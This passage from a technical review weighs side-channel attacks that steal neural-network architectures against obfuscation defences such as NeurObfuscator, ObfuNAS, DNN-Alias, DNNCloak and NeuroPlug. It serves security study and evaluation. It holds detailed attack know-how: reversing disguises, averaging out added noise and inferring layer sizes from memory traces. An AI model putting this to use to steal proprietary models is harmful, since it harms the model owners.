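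The 0.3% for NeurObfuscator is less impressive than it looks because the disguised network failed to train. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. An attacker would notice this at once and use another design. ReDLock's network did train, though more slowly. Ahmadi and colleagues do not explain why that network also managed only 0.3% when GoogLeNet reached 14%.

The stolen architecture helped the attacker much more in Hu and colleagues' test, but that attacker had to make the victim choose a particular wrong class from the 1,000 in ImageNet. In the NeuroUnlock test, any wrong answer appears to have counted and there were only ten classes, so an attack was more likely to succeed even if the substitute only roughly matched the victim.

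### Does random choice remove the pattern?

In tests by Ahmadi and colleagues, NeuroUnlock reduced ReDLock's LER from 0.74 to 0.60 on random networks. This suggests that machine learning can learn to reverse ReDLock, although they say it cannot because ReDLock has no pattern.

The attacker does not need to predict the coin flips, only to recognise their effects. Let T(f, r) be the disguised network that the tool produces from the original f and the random choices r. The attacker wants a rule D such that

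D(T(f, r)) = f for every r

If two different originals never produce the same disguised network, such a rule exists no matter how many random choices the defender makes. The merging rule above, for example, works whether the defender splits every convolution or chooses at random which ones to split.

Randomness protects the original only when different originals can lead to the same disguise. An identity layer with 1 × 1 filters, for instance, has the same shape as a real 1 × 1 convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels. Suppose that a real layer of this kind follows 5% of convolutions, and that the tool adds a false one half the time. The attacker sees exactly one such layer after a convolution in two situations:

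- a false layer and no real one: 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475
- a real layer and no false one: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

So 95% of these layers are fake, and an attacker who deletes every layer of this kind will usually be right. To make the attacker's guess much less accurate, the defender would have to add layers where real designs often have them, rather than deciding by coin flip.

Random choice does give the translator more to learn, because each original can now appear in many forms. NeuroUnlock had at most 1,600 networks to train on, and Ahmadi and colleagues did not test whether more would have helped. An attacker could easily make more, because ReDLock needs only 20 drafts for each network, while NeurObfuscator's search tests about 320 candidates. The same effort would produce about 16 times as many training pairs for ReDLock. The attacker could also train on all 20 drafts instead of only the best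 one.

ReDLock's main effect is therefore probably to increase the amount of training data the attack needs. Training the translator on progressively larger datasets would settle this. The LER would keep falling if the translator had been short of data, and level off if the disguises were ambiguous.

Drawing a new disguise for every release could weaken the protection. Each original layer appears in all versions, whole or in pieces, but a given false layer appears in only about half of them. A ten-layer network has 20 places where ReDLock might add an identity layer or a layer of zeros. Across eight versions, the expected number of false layers that appear in every one is 20/2⁸, or about 0.08. The true number would be somewhat higher, because ReDLock keeps the most heavily disguised of its drafts, but a few more versions would offset this. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026)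 considers a related threat, an attacker who collects the structures of protected models from several devices. In its tests on four kinds of network, splitting layers changed the structure most, and adding layers was among the methods that changed it least.

### Later attacks on disguised networks

Later attackers have reversed similar disguises, mostly with more access than a side channel provides. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, attacked obfuscated models in phone apps, including ones with extra layers. Their tool, DLModelExplorer, runs the app's model and alters the code of each operation to find those that don't affect the result. It identified the false operations with 99.89% accuracy and extracted 98.76% of the weights. This attack requires control over the running program, which a co-located observer doesn't have.

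Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, reversed changes much closer to those in NeurObfuscator. They wanted to recover watermarks, which owners hide in a model's weights to prove ownership. Thieves can disrupt watermarks by adding channels that leave the network's output unchanged. These channels may contain only zeros, cancel one another out, or take over part of an original channel's contribution.

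Their method, CANON, feeds sample inputs through the network and looks for channels whose values are always zero or always proportional to one another. In the earlier example of widening, CANON would merge the identical units h₂ and h₃ into one with an outgoing weight of 6, which restores the original. It then adjusts every later layer that uses the channel to match.

CANON recovered the watermark in every test, even when the changes were combined and spread over the whole network, and without needing their locations as input. A change that preserves the output has to obey exact rules, such as outgoing weights that add up to the original weight, so checking those rules can detect the change anywhere in the network. A side-channel observer cannot check weights, so copied channels remain much harder to detect from a trace. But similar rules apply to layer sizes. For example, the sizes of the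 pieces of a split convolution add up to the size of the original.

Similar attacks have targeted disguised weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes Collapse, an attack that undid the disguise on the weights of BERT-Base, a small language model, and succeeded at each stage of the recovery. A stronger form of obfuscation left the attacker no better off on average than someone without the weights, but this result applies only to Collapse.

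Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, tested a fixed disguise meant to hide a network's input images, rather than its architecture, from power side-channel attacks. Their defence replaces each pixel value with a nearby one that has a different number of 1s in binary, which changes the chip's power use. The substitutions are public and the same for every image. At the largest change they allowed, every attacking model they tested regained accuracy after retraining on altered images, and the defence reduced the victim's accuracy more than the attacker's. They concluded that a robust defence would need random or input-dependent changes.

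## 2022 to 2023: making stolen designs train badly and layers look alike

NeurObfuscator and ReDLock both pick the disguise that leads a simulated attacker to make the most layer errors. Of the next two defences, ObfuNAS is instead meant to leave the attacker with a design that reaches low accuracy when trained, and DNN-Alias is meant to make a network's layers produce similar traces.

### A disguise that trains better than the original

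In ObfuNAS, Zhou and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that the attacker can read the running network perfectly, including its connections and activation functions, and can train it as well as its owner could on similar data. Only the weights stay secret. A defence therefore can't rely on the attacker misreading kernels, so the network that runs must be one that trains badly when copied.

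Their motivating case is the victim with 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 whose disguise, chosen to look as different as possible, trained to 93.02%. The victim came from *NAS-Bench-101*, a public table of trained image classifiers that Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) built for research on architecture search. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre, 2023) examined all 423,624 designs in the table and found that their accuracies cluster near the top of the range. A design at 77.2% is far below most of them, so almost any large change would probably improve it, and few thieves would want it. The case proves that a very different design can still be useful, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens to a victim worth stealing.

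### Searching for the worst design

Architecture search normally looks for the most accurate design that fits a compute limit. ObfuNAS reverses the goal:

maximise L(W; validation data) subject to FLOPs(π) < τ

Here π is a candidate disguise, W its trained weights, L its error on data held back from training, and τ the limit on floating-point operations (FLOPs) per inference. An evolutionary algorithm searches the candidates, scoring each by its negative validation accuracy.

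Training every candidate would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues used three collections of designs whose accuracy they could obtain quickly. NAS-Bench-101 lists measured accuracies. NAS-Bench-301 covers about 10¹⁸ designs and has a model that predicts the accuracy of each. AlphaNet is one large trained network that contains smaller ones, each using part of its weights.

The disguised network must compute the same function as the victim, so some setting of its weights gives exactly the victim's accuracy. The thief's copy can do worse only if training fails to find that setting or another one as good. ObfuNAS therefore has to choose a design that is hard to train rather than one that is too small for the task.

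Zhou and colleagues use seven function-preserving transformations for this. Three enlarge the network, and two add connections, either a shortcut multiplied by zero or a layer of zeros. The other two replace average pooling or a skip connection (a path that carries a map past some layers unchanged) with an equivalent convolution. A thief then has to train that convolution to average or copy its input.

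They explain the effect of a shortcut with two parallel convolutions that read the same input. Treating everything as single numbers, the output is

y = w₁x + w₂x

A shortcut that also feeds the first convolution's output into the second gives

y = w₁x + w₂(w₁x + x)

The slope of y with respect to w₁, which training uses to update that weight, was x and is now x + w₂x. The updates of the two weights now depend on each other, and Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the design harder to train. But any two consecutive layers have the same dependence. For y = w₂w₁x, the slope with respect to w₁ is w₂x, and networks with many such layers train well. Only experiments can show whether the changed updates make training worse.

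### Results in three collections of designs

The table shows the most damaging disguises Zhou and colleagues found when they lifted the compute limit. The victims were designs with high accuracy for the computation they need. Accuracies are percentages, measured on CIFAR-10 for the first two collections and on ImageNet for AlphaNet. The table includes the smallest and largest of the eight AlphaNet victims.

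| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ObfuNAS disguise | Extra compute | NeurObfuscator disguise | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, first | 84.61 | 82.65 | 0% | 87.11 | 437% |
| NAS-Bench-101, second | 89.63 | 87.02 | 14% | 91.73 | 326% |
| NAS-Bench-101, third | 93.67 | 92.94 | 0% | 93.53 | 19% |
| NAS-Bench-301, first | 92.86 | 91.74 | 50% | 92.87 | 3% |
| NAS-Bench-301, second | 93.81 | 92.46 | 47% | 93.76 | 6% |
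| NAS-Bench-301, third | 94.46 | 93.14 | 31% | 94.41 | 2% |
| NAS-Bench-301, fourth | 94.69 | 93.68 | 20% | 95.65 (probably 94.65) | 6% |
| AlphaNet, smallest | 77.78 | 77.41 | 31% | 77.96 | 68% |
| AlphaNet, largest | 80.82 | 80.85 | 12% | 81.23 | 39% |

The 95.65 looks like a misprint, because the same paper gives 94.65 for a disguise of that victim with an identical operation count.

The best result is for the second victim in NAS-Bench-101, whose disguise trains to an accuracy 2.6 points lower than the original and uses 14% more compute. Added connections alone would have lowered the accuracy to 88.18% with no extra compute, and enlargement alone would have lowered it to 88.25%. In NAS-Bench-301, where the search could not add connections, nearly all of the accuracy loss came from replacing operations, and larger filters alone never lowered the stolen design's accuracy by more than 0.05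 points.

On AlphaNet, the disguises had almost no effect on accuracy. The largest drop was 0.37 points, and three of the eight disguises were slightly more accurate than their victims. The disguises there could only enlarge the network, and AlphaNet's designs contain residual connections, which make large networks easier to train. Zhou and colleagues also point to the shared weights, which AlphaNet's makers had optimised for small and large networks together. Nobody trained these disguises from scratch, so the AlphaNet figures are weak evidence of how hard they are to train.

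The comparison with NeurObfuscator is less informative than it looks. Zhou and colleagues left out NeurObfuscator's fusion and schedule changes, and the disguised networks that were more accurate than the first two victims used about four to five times as much computation. A network that much larger would often be more accurate anyway, and a defender who can accept only 2% more latency could not use it.

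ObfuNAS also counts operations instead of measuring time. Zhou and colleagues say that added shortcuts bring no latency overhead, but an addition still moves data to and from memory. Identity layers slowed Li and colleagues' convolutions far more than expected from their operation counts, so the 0.14 could correspond to a considerably larger slowdown on a GPU.

### Would a loss of 1% to 3% deter a thief?

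Zhou and colleagues argue that it would, because researchers in architecture search compete over single percentage points. The losses look larger as relative increases in errors. The second victim in NAS-Bench-101 misclassifies 10.37% of images and its disguise misclassifies 12.98%, a quarter more. For the third victim, the increase is about an eighth.

This matters most to a company that wants to match a rival's accuracy at the same running cost, because it would not get the advantage it hoped to steal. A company that only wants a good classifier could use a public design instead. It could also recover a point or two of accuracy by training the stolen design with a better procedure than the victim used, whereas ObfuNAS assumes that the thief trains only as well as the victim did. Lopes and colleagues cite a study in which the training procedure usually affected the final accuracy more than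 the method used to find the architecture.

The lower accuracy probably matters very little if the attacker uses the substitute model to craft adversarial inputs. A substitute that classifies 87% of images correctly instead of 90% has still learned most of the same patterns as the victim model, and the earlier attacks worked with substitutes from other families of networks. Zhou and colleagues did not test substitutes for this purpose.

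Part of the measured accuracy loss may also be due to chance, because a search that picks the least accurate of many candidates tends to pick designs whose training happened to go badly. A thief who retrained the design would, on average, get a slightly better result.

### Removing the shortcuts before training

Zhou and colleagues say an attacker would find it hard to undo the added connections during training. But an attacker can delete them before training, and for two of the three NAS-Bench-101 victims this would restore the original architecture exactly, because added shortcuts were the only change.

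The attacker does not know which connections are false, but there are few to try. The attacker can train versions with different connections removed and keep the one that scores best on validation data. Designs in NAS-Bench-101 repeat one small block, or cell, with at most nine connections. Training one design takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, according to *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020). Removing each connection in turn would take at most nine training runs, or about 6.3 GPU-hours, and would expose a single false shortcut. Trying every subset of nine connections would take 512 runs, or about 358 GPU-hours.

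The number of subsets of shortcuts grows quickly in networks without a repeated cell, but an attacker could avoid testing them one by one. They could put a multiplier on every suspicious shortcut, start it at zero and adjust it during training, so the copy would begin with the victim's own connections. The trace might also reveal the false shortcuts. A real residual connection adds two maps without first multiplying one by a constant, so a separate multiplication kernel would identify the false ones, unless the compiler merged it into the addition. Zhou and colleagues did not test deleting shortcuts or any other way of reversing the disguise.

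A better measure of such a defence would be the total compute the thief needs to reach the victim's accuracy, including failed attempts. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define security this way for a related problem, in which a company publishes its weights but wants to stop others from fine-tuning them. They take the minimum compute over all strategies the attacker could carry out, including any search for good settings. By that measure, one false shortcut in a nine-connection cell raises the thief's compute at most tenfold, from 0.7 to 7 GPU-hours.

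### Other ways to make a copy train badly

Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that simple changes which preserve a network's function exactly are easy to detect and reverse, so their method makes a more drastic change. It replaces each block of fully connected layers in a language model with a chain of 140 to 150 very thin layers, trained to imitate the block. Running the chain takes little memory, but training it requires storing intermediate values for every layer. Fine-tuning the locked model to its best result took at least 6.4 times the computation that the original needed to reach the same point. No attack they tried, such as converting the chains back, made it possible to adapt the model with little computation.

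Locking a model with 0.6 billion parameters reduced its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 40.3% to 36.8%. For a model with 8 billion, processing the input took between 1.22 and 2.35 times as long at the greatest depth, depending on the input's length. The method would probably not protect an architecture from a side-channel thief, who has no weights to adapt. A thief who saw 28 groups of thin layers, for example, could replace each group with an ordinary block.

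A defender who falsifies the trace instead of changing the network has more freedom, because the design the attacker sees doesn't have to compute anything useful. Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023) did this on an FPGA in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*. They treated making the stolen design less similar to the real one and making it less useful as separate goals. To make it less useful, they searched for the worst design their accelerator could run and added power noise to steer the attacker's predictor towards it. For CIFAR-10, that design was a single small convolution followed by one fully connected layer.

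Their victims averaged 60.3% accuracy and the stolen designs 42.9%, a gap about seven times as large as ObfuNAS's best. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, the stolen designs still reached 93.8%, against 95.4% for the victims. An attacker who recovered a two-layer network from a victim that ran much longer might well become suspicious. Yan and colleagues also write that ObfuNAS reduces the victim's accuracy by about 1%, but Zhou and colleagues report no such loss, and their changes preserve the victim's output.

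*ArchLock* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2024), a follow-up to ObfuNAS, uses no disguise. It searches for an original design that does well on its own task but badly on others. This reduced performance on other tasks by up to 30% in one benchmark and 50% in another, while losing under 2% on the intended task. The design contains no false parts for a thief to remove, but it does not protect against a rival who wants it for the same task.

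### Why one disguised network did not train at all

In NeuroUnlock, Ahmadi and colleagues could not get a VGG-11 disguised by NeurObfuscator to train on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues found that designs disguised by the same tool reached 87% to 94% accuracy on the same dataset. Three differences could explain the disagreement.

The most important difference may be which network each group trained. In *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi and colleagues trained both a disguised VGG-11 and the network that the standard attack recovered from its trace. The disguised network trained about as well as the original, but the recovered one never converged, and its accuracy ended 75% lower. Such a copy contains the predictor's mistakes as well as the defender's changes, and it may put layers in an order that no designer would choose. Zhou and colleagues assume perfect recovery, so the thief in their study never trains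 a copy with those mistakes. If the failed network in the NeuroUnlock test was also a misread copy, the two findings do not conflict.

The networks differed too. VGG-11 is a plain chain of layers, and adding layers to such a chain can make it much harder to train. The designs in NAS-Bench-101 share an overall structure that suits training, and every disguise had to be one of those designs.

Ahmadi and colleagues also report training for 30 passes over the data at one learning rate, and even the original VGG-11 reached only 70% accuracy that way. Every design in NAS-Bench-101 was trained for 108 passes. A network whose accuracy stays exactly at chance often needs only a different learning rate or different starting weights, and a thief would try those before giving up. The failure is therefore weak evidence that NeurObfuscator makes designs useless.

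### Making layers resemble one another

DNN-Alias addresses the reason that side-channel attacks work at all, which is that different types of layer leave different marks in the trace. If their marks overlapped, any predictor would struggle. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore replaced the LER as the goal of the search with a measure of how much the kernels differ:

SD = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1) )

N is the number of kernels, xᵢ is the value for kernel i, and x̄ is the average. They calculate this standard deviation separately for cycles, memory reads and memory writes, then add the results. The aim is to minimise the sum while keeping the running time T within the budget B:

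T ≤ (1 + B) × T\*

T\* is the original running time. The tool uses the branching, deepening and skipping changes from NeurObfuscator, and its genetic algorithm has the same population of 16 and about 20 generations. The first generation consists of disguises made with ReDLock's coin flips. The defender no longer has to profile thousands of random networks and train simulated attackers, although the tool still runs every candidate on the GPU. Unlike NeurObfuscator's search, this one cannot exploit the quirks of a particular predictor.

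But the standard deviation is a poor measure of how alike layers look. Four kernels that take 100, 200, 300 and 400 cycles have a standard deviation of 129. If the defender splits each one into four equal pieces, the trace has four kernels each of 25, 50, 75 and 100 cycles, and the standard deviation falls by 78%, to 29. The four groups are still as easy to tell apart as before, because the ratios between them have not changed. Adding the three features together is also a problem, because if memory traffic is in bytes and time is in cycles, whichever has the larger numbers dominates the sum.

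The published scoring formula is odder still. The search tries to make this score as low as possible:

score = (sum of standard deviations) × ((T − (1 + B) × T\*) / T\*)²

The second factor is the squared distance from the budget, so it is zero for any candidate that uses exactly the budget, however different its layers are. With a budget of 20%, a candidate that adds 19.9% and has a standard deviation of 80 scores 0.00008. One that adds 15% and has a standard deviation of 40 scores 0.1, which is 1,250 times worse, although its layers are more alike and it runs faster. The small constant ε in NeurObfuscator's formula limits this effect. Unless the released tool scales the budget differently from the formula, DNN-Alias mostly searches for networks whose running time is close to the budget.

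### How the standard attack and NeuroUnlock fared

Ahmadi and colleagues tested DNN-Alias on the same four VGG and ResNet models as before, with budgets of 0.2 and 0.6, meaning 20% and 60% extra running time. They also disguised 700 random networks with the 0.2 budget.

| Test on the VGG and ResNet models | Average LER |
|---|---|
| Standard attack, no disguise | 0.05 |
| Standard attack, DNN-Alias, budget 0.2 | 1.7 |
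| Standard attack, DNN-Alias, budget 0.6 | 1.96 |
| NeuroUnlock, DNN-Alias | 0.9 or 1.1 |
| NeuroUnlock, NeurObfuscator | 0.31 |

At equal budgets, DNN-Alias raised the LER about 2.5 times as much as NeurObfuscator. On the random networks, the LER ranged from 0.3 to 3.5. The paper compares a figure of 1.2 with the averages for NeurObfuscator and ReDLock, but this figure comes from fitting a straight line to the results, so the comparison is approximate.

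The LER between the disguised networks and the originals is much smaller. Ahmadi and colleagues report an average of 0.1, or two layers in a network of 20, and present this as a strength because small changes keep the overhead down. But an attacker who read the disguised trace correctly would have almost the whole architecture. Nearly all the protection depends on the attacker's predictor having been trained only on undisguised networks. An attacker who retrained it on networks disguised with DNN-Alias might get an LER close to 0.1 without reversing the disguise. However, the 0.1 average is hard to reconcile with a search that begins by changing about seven layers in every eight, so it may not count all the added layers.

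The paper reports an LER of 1.1 after the NeuroUnlock attack in its summary of key results, but 0.9 in the section that describes the test. The difference matters because, by the paper's standard, an LER above 1 is secure. The 0.9 is probably right, since it fits the claim that DNN-Alias is about three times as robust as NeurObfuscator (0.9 / 0.31 = 2.9). The attack halved the LER, from 1.8 to 0.9, which is close to the 52% reduction for NeurObfuscator and well above the 14% for ReDLock on the same models.

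NeuroUnlock learns from pairs of disguised and original networks, so a fair test requires retraining it on pairs made with the new tool. The paper doesn't describe doing this. It lists the GPU, the victim's inputs and outputs and a public dataset among the attacker's resources, but not the obfuscation tool, which the attacker in the NeuroUnlock paper had. The 0.9 therefore probably measures how well a translator trained on one tool's disguises works on another's. The 700 random networks would have provided training pairs without extra work. Making 2,000 pairs, the number NeuroUnlock used for NeurObfuscator, would take about as many trial runs as it did then, because the two tools' searches are the same size.

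The adversarial test used VGG-11 again. Images made with the design that the standard attack recovered fooled the victim in 0.2% of cases, but as in the NeuroUnlock test, this figure came from a copy that failed to train. NeuroUnlock raised the rate to 51% on average. Ahmadi and colleagues still call the attack ineffective, though fooling a classifier about half the time would probably be useful to an attacker. DNN-Alias gives no protection by ObfuNAS's standard, which assumes that the thief reads the running network perfectly, because the disguised VGG-11 trains as well as the original.

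Ahmadi and colleagues report that DNN-Alias increases the time spent on memory reads by 13% and on writes by 40%, but reduces computation time by 25%. The reduction is surprising because none of DNN-Alias's changes removes any multiplications. It would make sense if the figures are averages per kernel, because splitting a layer creates more kernels that each do less work. They report an overall running time of about 1.4 times the original, midway between the two budgets.

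### What identical traces would cost

In the paper's example, ResNet-20, the standard deviation of the kernels' running times fell 32%, from 80,321 to 54,448 cycles. If every difference between layers shrank by that proportion, two kernels whose running times had differed by 100,000 cycles would still differ by 68,000, and an attacker can measure far smaller differences.

By a rough calculation, the disguise removes only about a tenth of what the attacker could learn from one kernel's running time. This assumes that running times follow a normal distribution and that measurement error is 2% of the original spread. The running time then carries ½ × log₂(1 + 50²) = 5.6 bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. After a 32% reduction in spread, it carries 5.1 bits. The standard attack did badly against DNN-Alias because the traces were unfamiliar, though they were still far from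 identical.

Layers can in principle be made to look identical, and VGG-11 illustrates the overhead. For CIFAR-10 images, its eight convolutions range from 3 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 map to 512 of each on a 2 × 2 map. Together they need about 153 million multiplications, and the largest needs 38 million. The table shows what equalising them would take, assuming the compiler merges normalisation and ReLU into the convolutions and the GPU reads each value from memory once.

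| What the defender equalises | Multiplications | Memory reads | Memory writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of work and traffic, with dummy operations | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 3.5 times |
| Shape: 512 input and output channels on a 32 × 32 map | 127 times | 2.5 times | 28 times |

The first option adds much less overhead, but the dummy operations would also have to reproduce the cache behaviour of real ones, or an attacker with cache counters could tell them apart. The second avoids that problem by running the same kernel every time, but no operator would accept the overhead. Neither row includes the five pooling layers or the fully connected layers at the end. If normalisation, ReLU and pooling ran as separate kernels, 29 kernels would each have to last as long as the largest convolution, and the network would take about seven times as long, compared with the 1.6 times allowed by DNN-Alias's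 larger budget.

Flattening also has a high overhead on other side channels. Yan and colleagues cite a defence that protects an encryption circuit by smoothing the voltage of an FPGA. It doubled the chip area and raised power use by 50%. Even if a GPU trace were perfectly flat, an observer could still count the kernels. Hiding the network's depth would mean adding dummy layers up to a fixed number, each as slow as the slowest real one.

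## 2022 to 2024: repeated measurement and the limits of added noise

Padding every layer until they all look alike adds too much overhead, so some defenders add a random amount of extra work instead. But a deployed network runs repeatedly, so an observer can record many runs and compare them to remove most kinds of noise.

### What many runs reveal

Suppose that an attacker wants to know X, the amount of data a layer writes to memory. The defender adds N dummy writes, so the attacker measures

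Y = X + N

X stays the same because the network does not change. If the defender draws N afresh for each inference, the average of n measurements approaches X plus the mean of N. Its typical error is

σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Recording a hundred times as many runs makes the error ten times smaller.

The first convolution of ResNet-18 writes 802,816 values. Adding a uniformly random number of dummy writes between 0 and 400,000 creates noise with a standard deviation of about 115,500.

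| Runs recorded | Typical error of the average, after subtracting the mean noise | Expected gap between the lowest reading and the true size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115,500 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 11,500 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,150 | 40 |

Dummy traffic can only add to the total, so the average settles near 1,002,816, and the attacker has to know the mean of the noise to correct it. The attacker can use the lowest reading without correction, because the noise is occasionally close to zero. After 100 runs, the lowest reading is typically within 0.5% of the true size, closer than most of DeepSniffer's estimates.

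Kocher noted in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) that the number of measurements an attacker needs rises roughly as the square of the noise. In his example, an encryption system whose running time varies by 10 milliseconds can be broken with 1,000 measurements. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises that to 10 million, but the delay has to average several seconds. Few operators could add that much delay to every inference, and an attacker might still collect 10 million measurements from a busy service within days.

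Averaging requires the attacker to know which parts of two traces correspond. If the defender inserts different dummy kernels in each run, everything after them shifts, and averaging the raw traces mixes measurements of different operations. The attacker therefore has to align the traces before averaging them.

Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, attacked MACPruning, a defence for the weights of small networks on microcontrollers. In each inference, MACPruning skips a random selection of the less important pixels in the input image. The chip therefore uses a given weight at a different moment each time, and the designers expected the number of traces an attacker needs to grow exponentially. But the program has to check whether each pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. The three possible outcomes leave patterns of different lengths in the trace.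 Casalino and colleagues used these patterns to cut the unimportant pixels out of each trace, then joined up the rest. They recovered 96% of the important weights they targeted.

The researchers who attacked MACPruning used their own version of it, because its designers had not released theirs. They argue that the weakness lies in the method itself, which always processes the important pixels and only sometimes processes the others. An attacker could identify dummy layers in the same way if those layers appeared in some runs but not in others.

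### A disguise that never changes

Static obfuscation, such as NeurObfuscator's, adds the same noise N to the true signal X in every run, so averaging removes only the attacker's measurement error and leaves exactly X + N. Ten million runs reveal no more about N than a handful do, and the defense works only while the attacker doesn't know N.

A fixed secret can therefore withstand repeated measurement better than changing noise, provided the attacker cannot work it out another way. NeuroUnlock worked out such a secret by learning from examples made with the defender's tool. If every layer had the same offset, the attacker could find it by subtraction. An attacker who supplies a 224 × 224 colour image knows that the first layer has to read 150,528 values. If the trace shows 172,928, the offset is 22,400, and the attacker can subtract it from the count for every other layer.

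The number of runs an observer can record also depends on when the leak happens. *CloakLM* (2026), a defence for language models served on GPUs, shuffles the layout of the weights in memory as the model loads and adds noise traffic to the PCIe link. According to its designers, shuffling again during inference would add little protection against someone watching that link, because the weights stay on the GPU after loading. A model may load once and then answer requests for weeks, so an observer has far fewer chances to average out noise added during loading.

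### DNNCloak's false layers and hidden buffer

Che and Wang (2022), in *DNNCloak*, combine fixed and random changes in a design for specialised accelerators. They trust the chip but not the memory outside it. They assume an attacker who probes the memory bus and sees every address and whether the chip reads or writes there, but not the encrypted contents.

Shuffling addresses does not hide the reads of freshly written data that mark layer boundaries, so DNNCloak adds false boundaries. It splits a convolution into sublayers that each handle part of the input. With two sublayers, the first reads half the input and writes half the output. The second reads the other half of the input and the first sublayer's output, then writes the combined result. Its arithmetic does not need the first sublayer's output, but reading it makes the two sublayers look to an attacker like one layer feeding the next.

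DNNCloak also hides sizes by keeping a random part of each feature map in a 16 or 32 KB on-chip buffer, so that part never crosses the bus. Finally, it adds dummy accesses to pooling layers, which otherwise make about 32 accesses per millisecond, compared with 95 for convolutions.

Che and Wang reported the protection for AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. The divide rate is the average number of sublayers per layer.

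| Divide rate | Possible structures | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 24 | 57.30% |
| 8 | 5.53 × 10⁸ | 43.56% |
| 16 | 8.94 × 10¹⁰ | 11.56% |
| 32 | 1.28 × 10¹³ | 0.91% |

The large counts match the number of ways to place the layer boundaries among the sublayers. AlexNet has eight layers, so a divide rate of 32 produces 256 sublayers with 255 gaps between them. Seven of those gaps are real boundaries, and there are 1.28 × 10¹³ ways to choose them. The same calculation gives the figures for divide rates of 8 and 16. The counts therefore apply to an attacker who knows how many layers there are but has no information about where any of them begins.

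A real attacker would probably have a clue to where the layer boundaries are. DNNCloak keeps a layer's filters on the chip while its sublayers run, so the accelerator fetches new filters only when a real layer starts. Che and Wang scramble the addresses to hide the filters' location, but an attacker can still see that the chip reads those addresses and never writes to them. An attacker who marked each fetch of new read-only data might find the true boundaries without searching.

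The retraining accuracy is also weaker evidence of protection than it looks. Random guessing among 100 classes gives 1%, so the network at the highest divide rate did not train. A thief who sees that failure knows to try another candidate, as with the disguised VGG-11 in the NeuroUnlock test.

Repeated measurement weakens the hidden buffer too, if the chip holds back a new random amount in each run. If a sublayer produces 100 KB and the chip holds back up to 32 KB, the attacker sees between 68 and 100 KB. Because this noise only lowers the readings, the highest one is closest to the true size, and after 100 runs it would typically reach 99.7 KB.

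Che and Wang measured the overhead by simulating the memory system and counting memory cycles. Splitting and buffering added 6% to 28% on four networks, and the dummy pooling traffic brought the average increase to 26%. A separate pruning step sets the smallest 40% of the weights to zero and stores the rest compactly. This step accounts for their headline figure, that protected networks need only 86% as many cycles as unprotected ones. An operator could prune an unprotected network as well, so 26% is the better estimate of the overhead of hiding the architecture.

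### Three ways to strip out the noise

Shrivastava and Sarangi made the general case against these defences in *NeuroPlug*. The attacker they assume also reads the memory bus, can choose the network's inputs, and can run the network as many times and on as many devices as necessary. This attacker applies three methods in turn.

The attacker starts with statistical analysis, comparing runs to find noise that averages out and comparing layers to find data that serves no purpose. In one example, a small VGG-16 layer protected by the defence of Liu and colleagues makes 1,568 real writes and 784 dummy ones. The next layer never reads the dummy data, so the attacker deletes it. A defender might make the noise depend on the input or the individual chip, but the attacker can vary both.

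A constant often remains after this, such as the mean of the noise. If the designers built that constant into the hardware, an insider can leak it. This objection follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The offset of 22,400 used above is Shrivastava and Sarangi's example.

An attacker who knows how networks are typically built can narrow the remaining choices. Feature maps are usually square, so a layer's size is a square number multiplied by the number of channels. The attacker can rule out any size that has no square factor larger than 1. About 61% of whole numbers have none, so this rule alone leaves about 39% of the candidates for each layer.

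In DNNCloak, a sublayer writes the previous sublayer's output back unchanged. Real layers rarely do this, so Shrivastava and Sarangi look for encrypted values that stay the same. But Che and Wang chose a form of encryption that uses a fresh mask for every write, so an unchanged value should look different each time. If the accelerator encrypts feature maps this way, that clue disappears, although the one from the filters remains.

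The attacker can also choose inputs that make a layer reveal more. Some accelerators save memory by storing only non-zero values, and the HuffDuff attack uses the number of these values to find the width of a filter. It feeds in images that are all zeros except for a single 1. In the middle of the image, that 1 affects up to nine outputs per channel through a 3 × 3 filter and 25 through a 5 × 5 filter. At the edge, these numbers fall to six and 15. In SparseLock, Shrivastava and Sarangi objected that neither NeurObfuscator's widening and padding nor encrypting the weights changes the number of non-zero values.

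With these methods, Shrivastava and Sarangi report breaking six published defences, including DNNCloak, NeurObfuscator, ObfuNAS and the shuffling by Liu and colleagues. The hardest to break took 60,000 runs. They used simulated accelerators and estimate that this many runs on real ones would take 8 to 10 hours, or about half a second per run.

The result is most convincing for defences that add changing noise or write useless data, and less so for NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS, which choose a different disguise for every network. No constant in the hardware describes that disguise, so an insider at the chip maker cannot leak it. An attacker who averages repeated measurements learns the exact sizes in the disguised network, but still needs something like NeuroUnlock to recover the original.

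### Multiplying as well as adding

NeuroPlug's own defence compresses the data before it leaves the chip. The attacker then measures

Y = CX + N

where C is the compressed size divided by the original size. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that feature maps in nine well-known networks shrank by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to 40. If the attacker sees 100,000 bytes and there is no added noise, the original could be anything from 150,000 bytes to 4 million.

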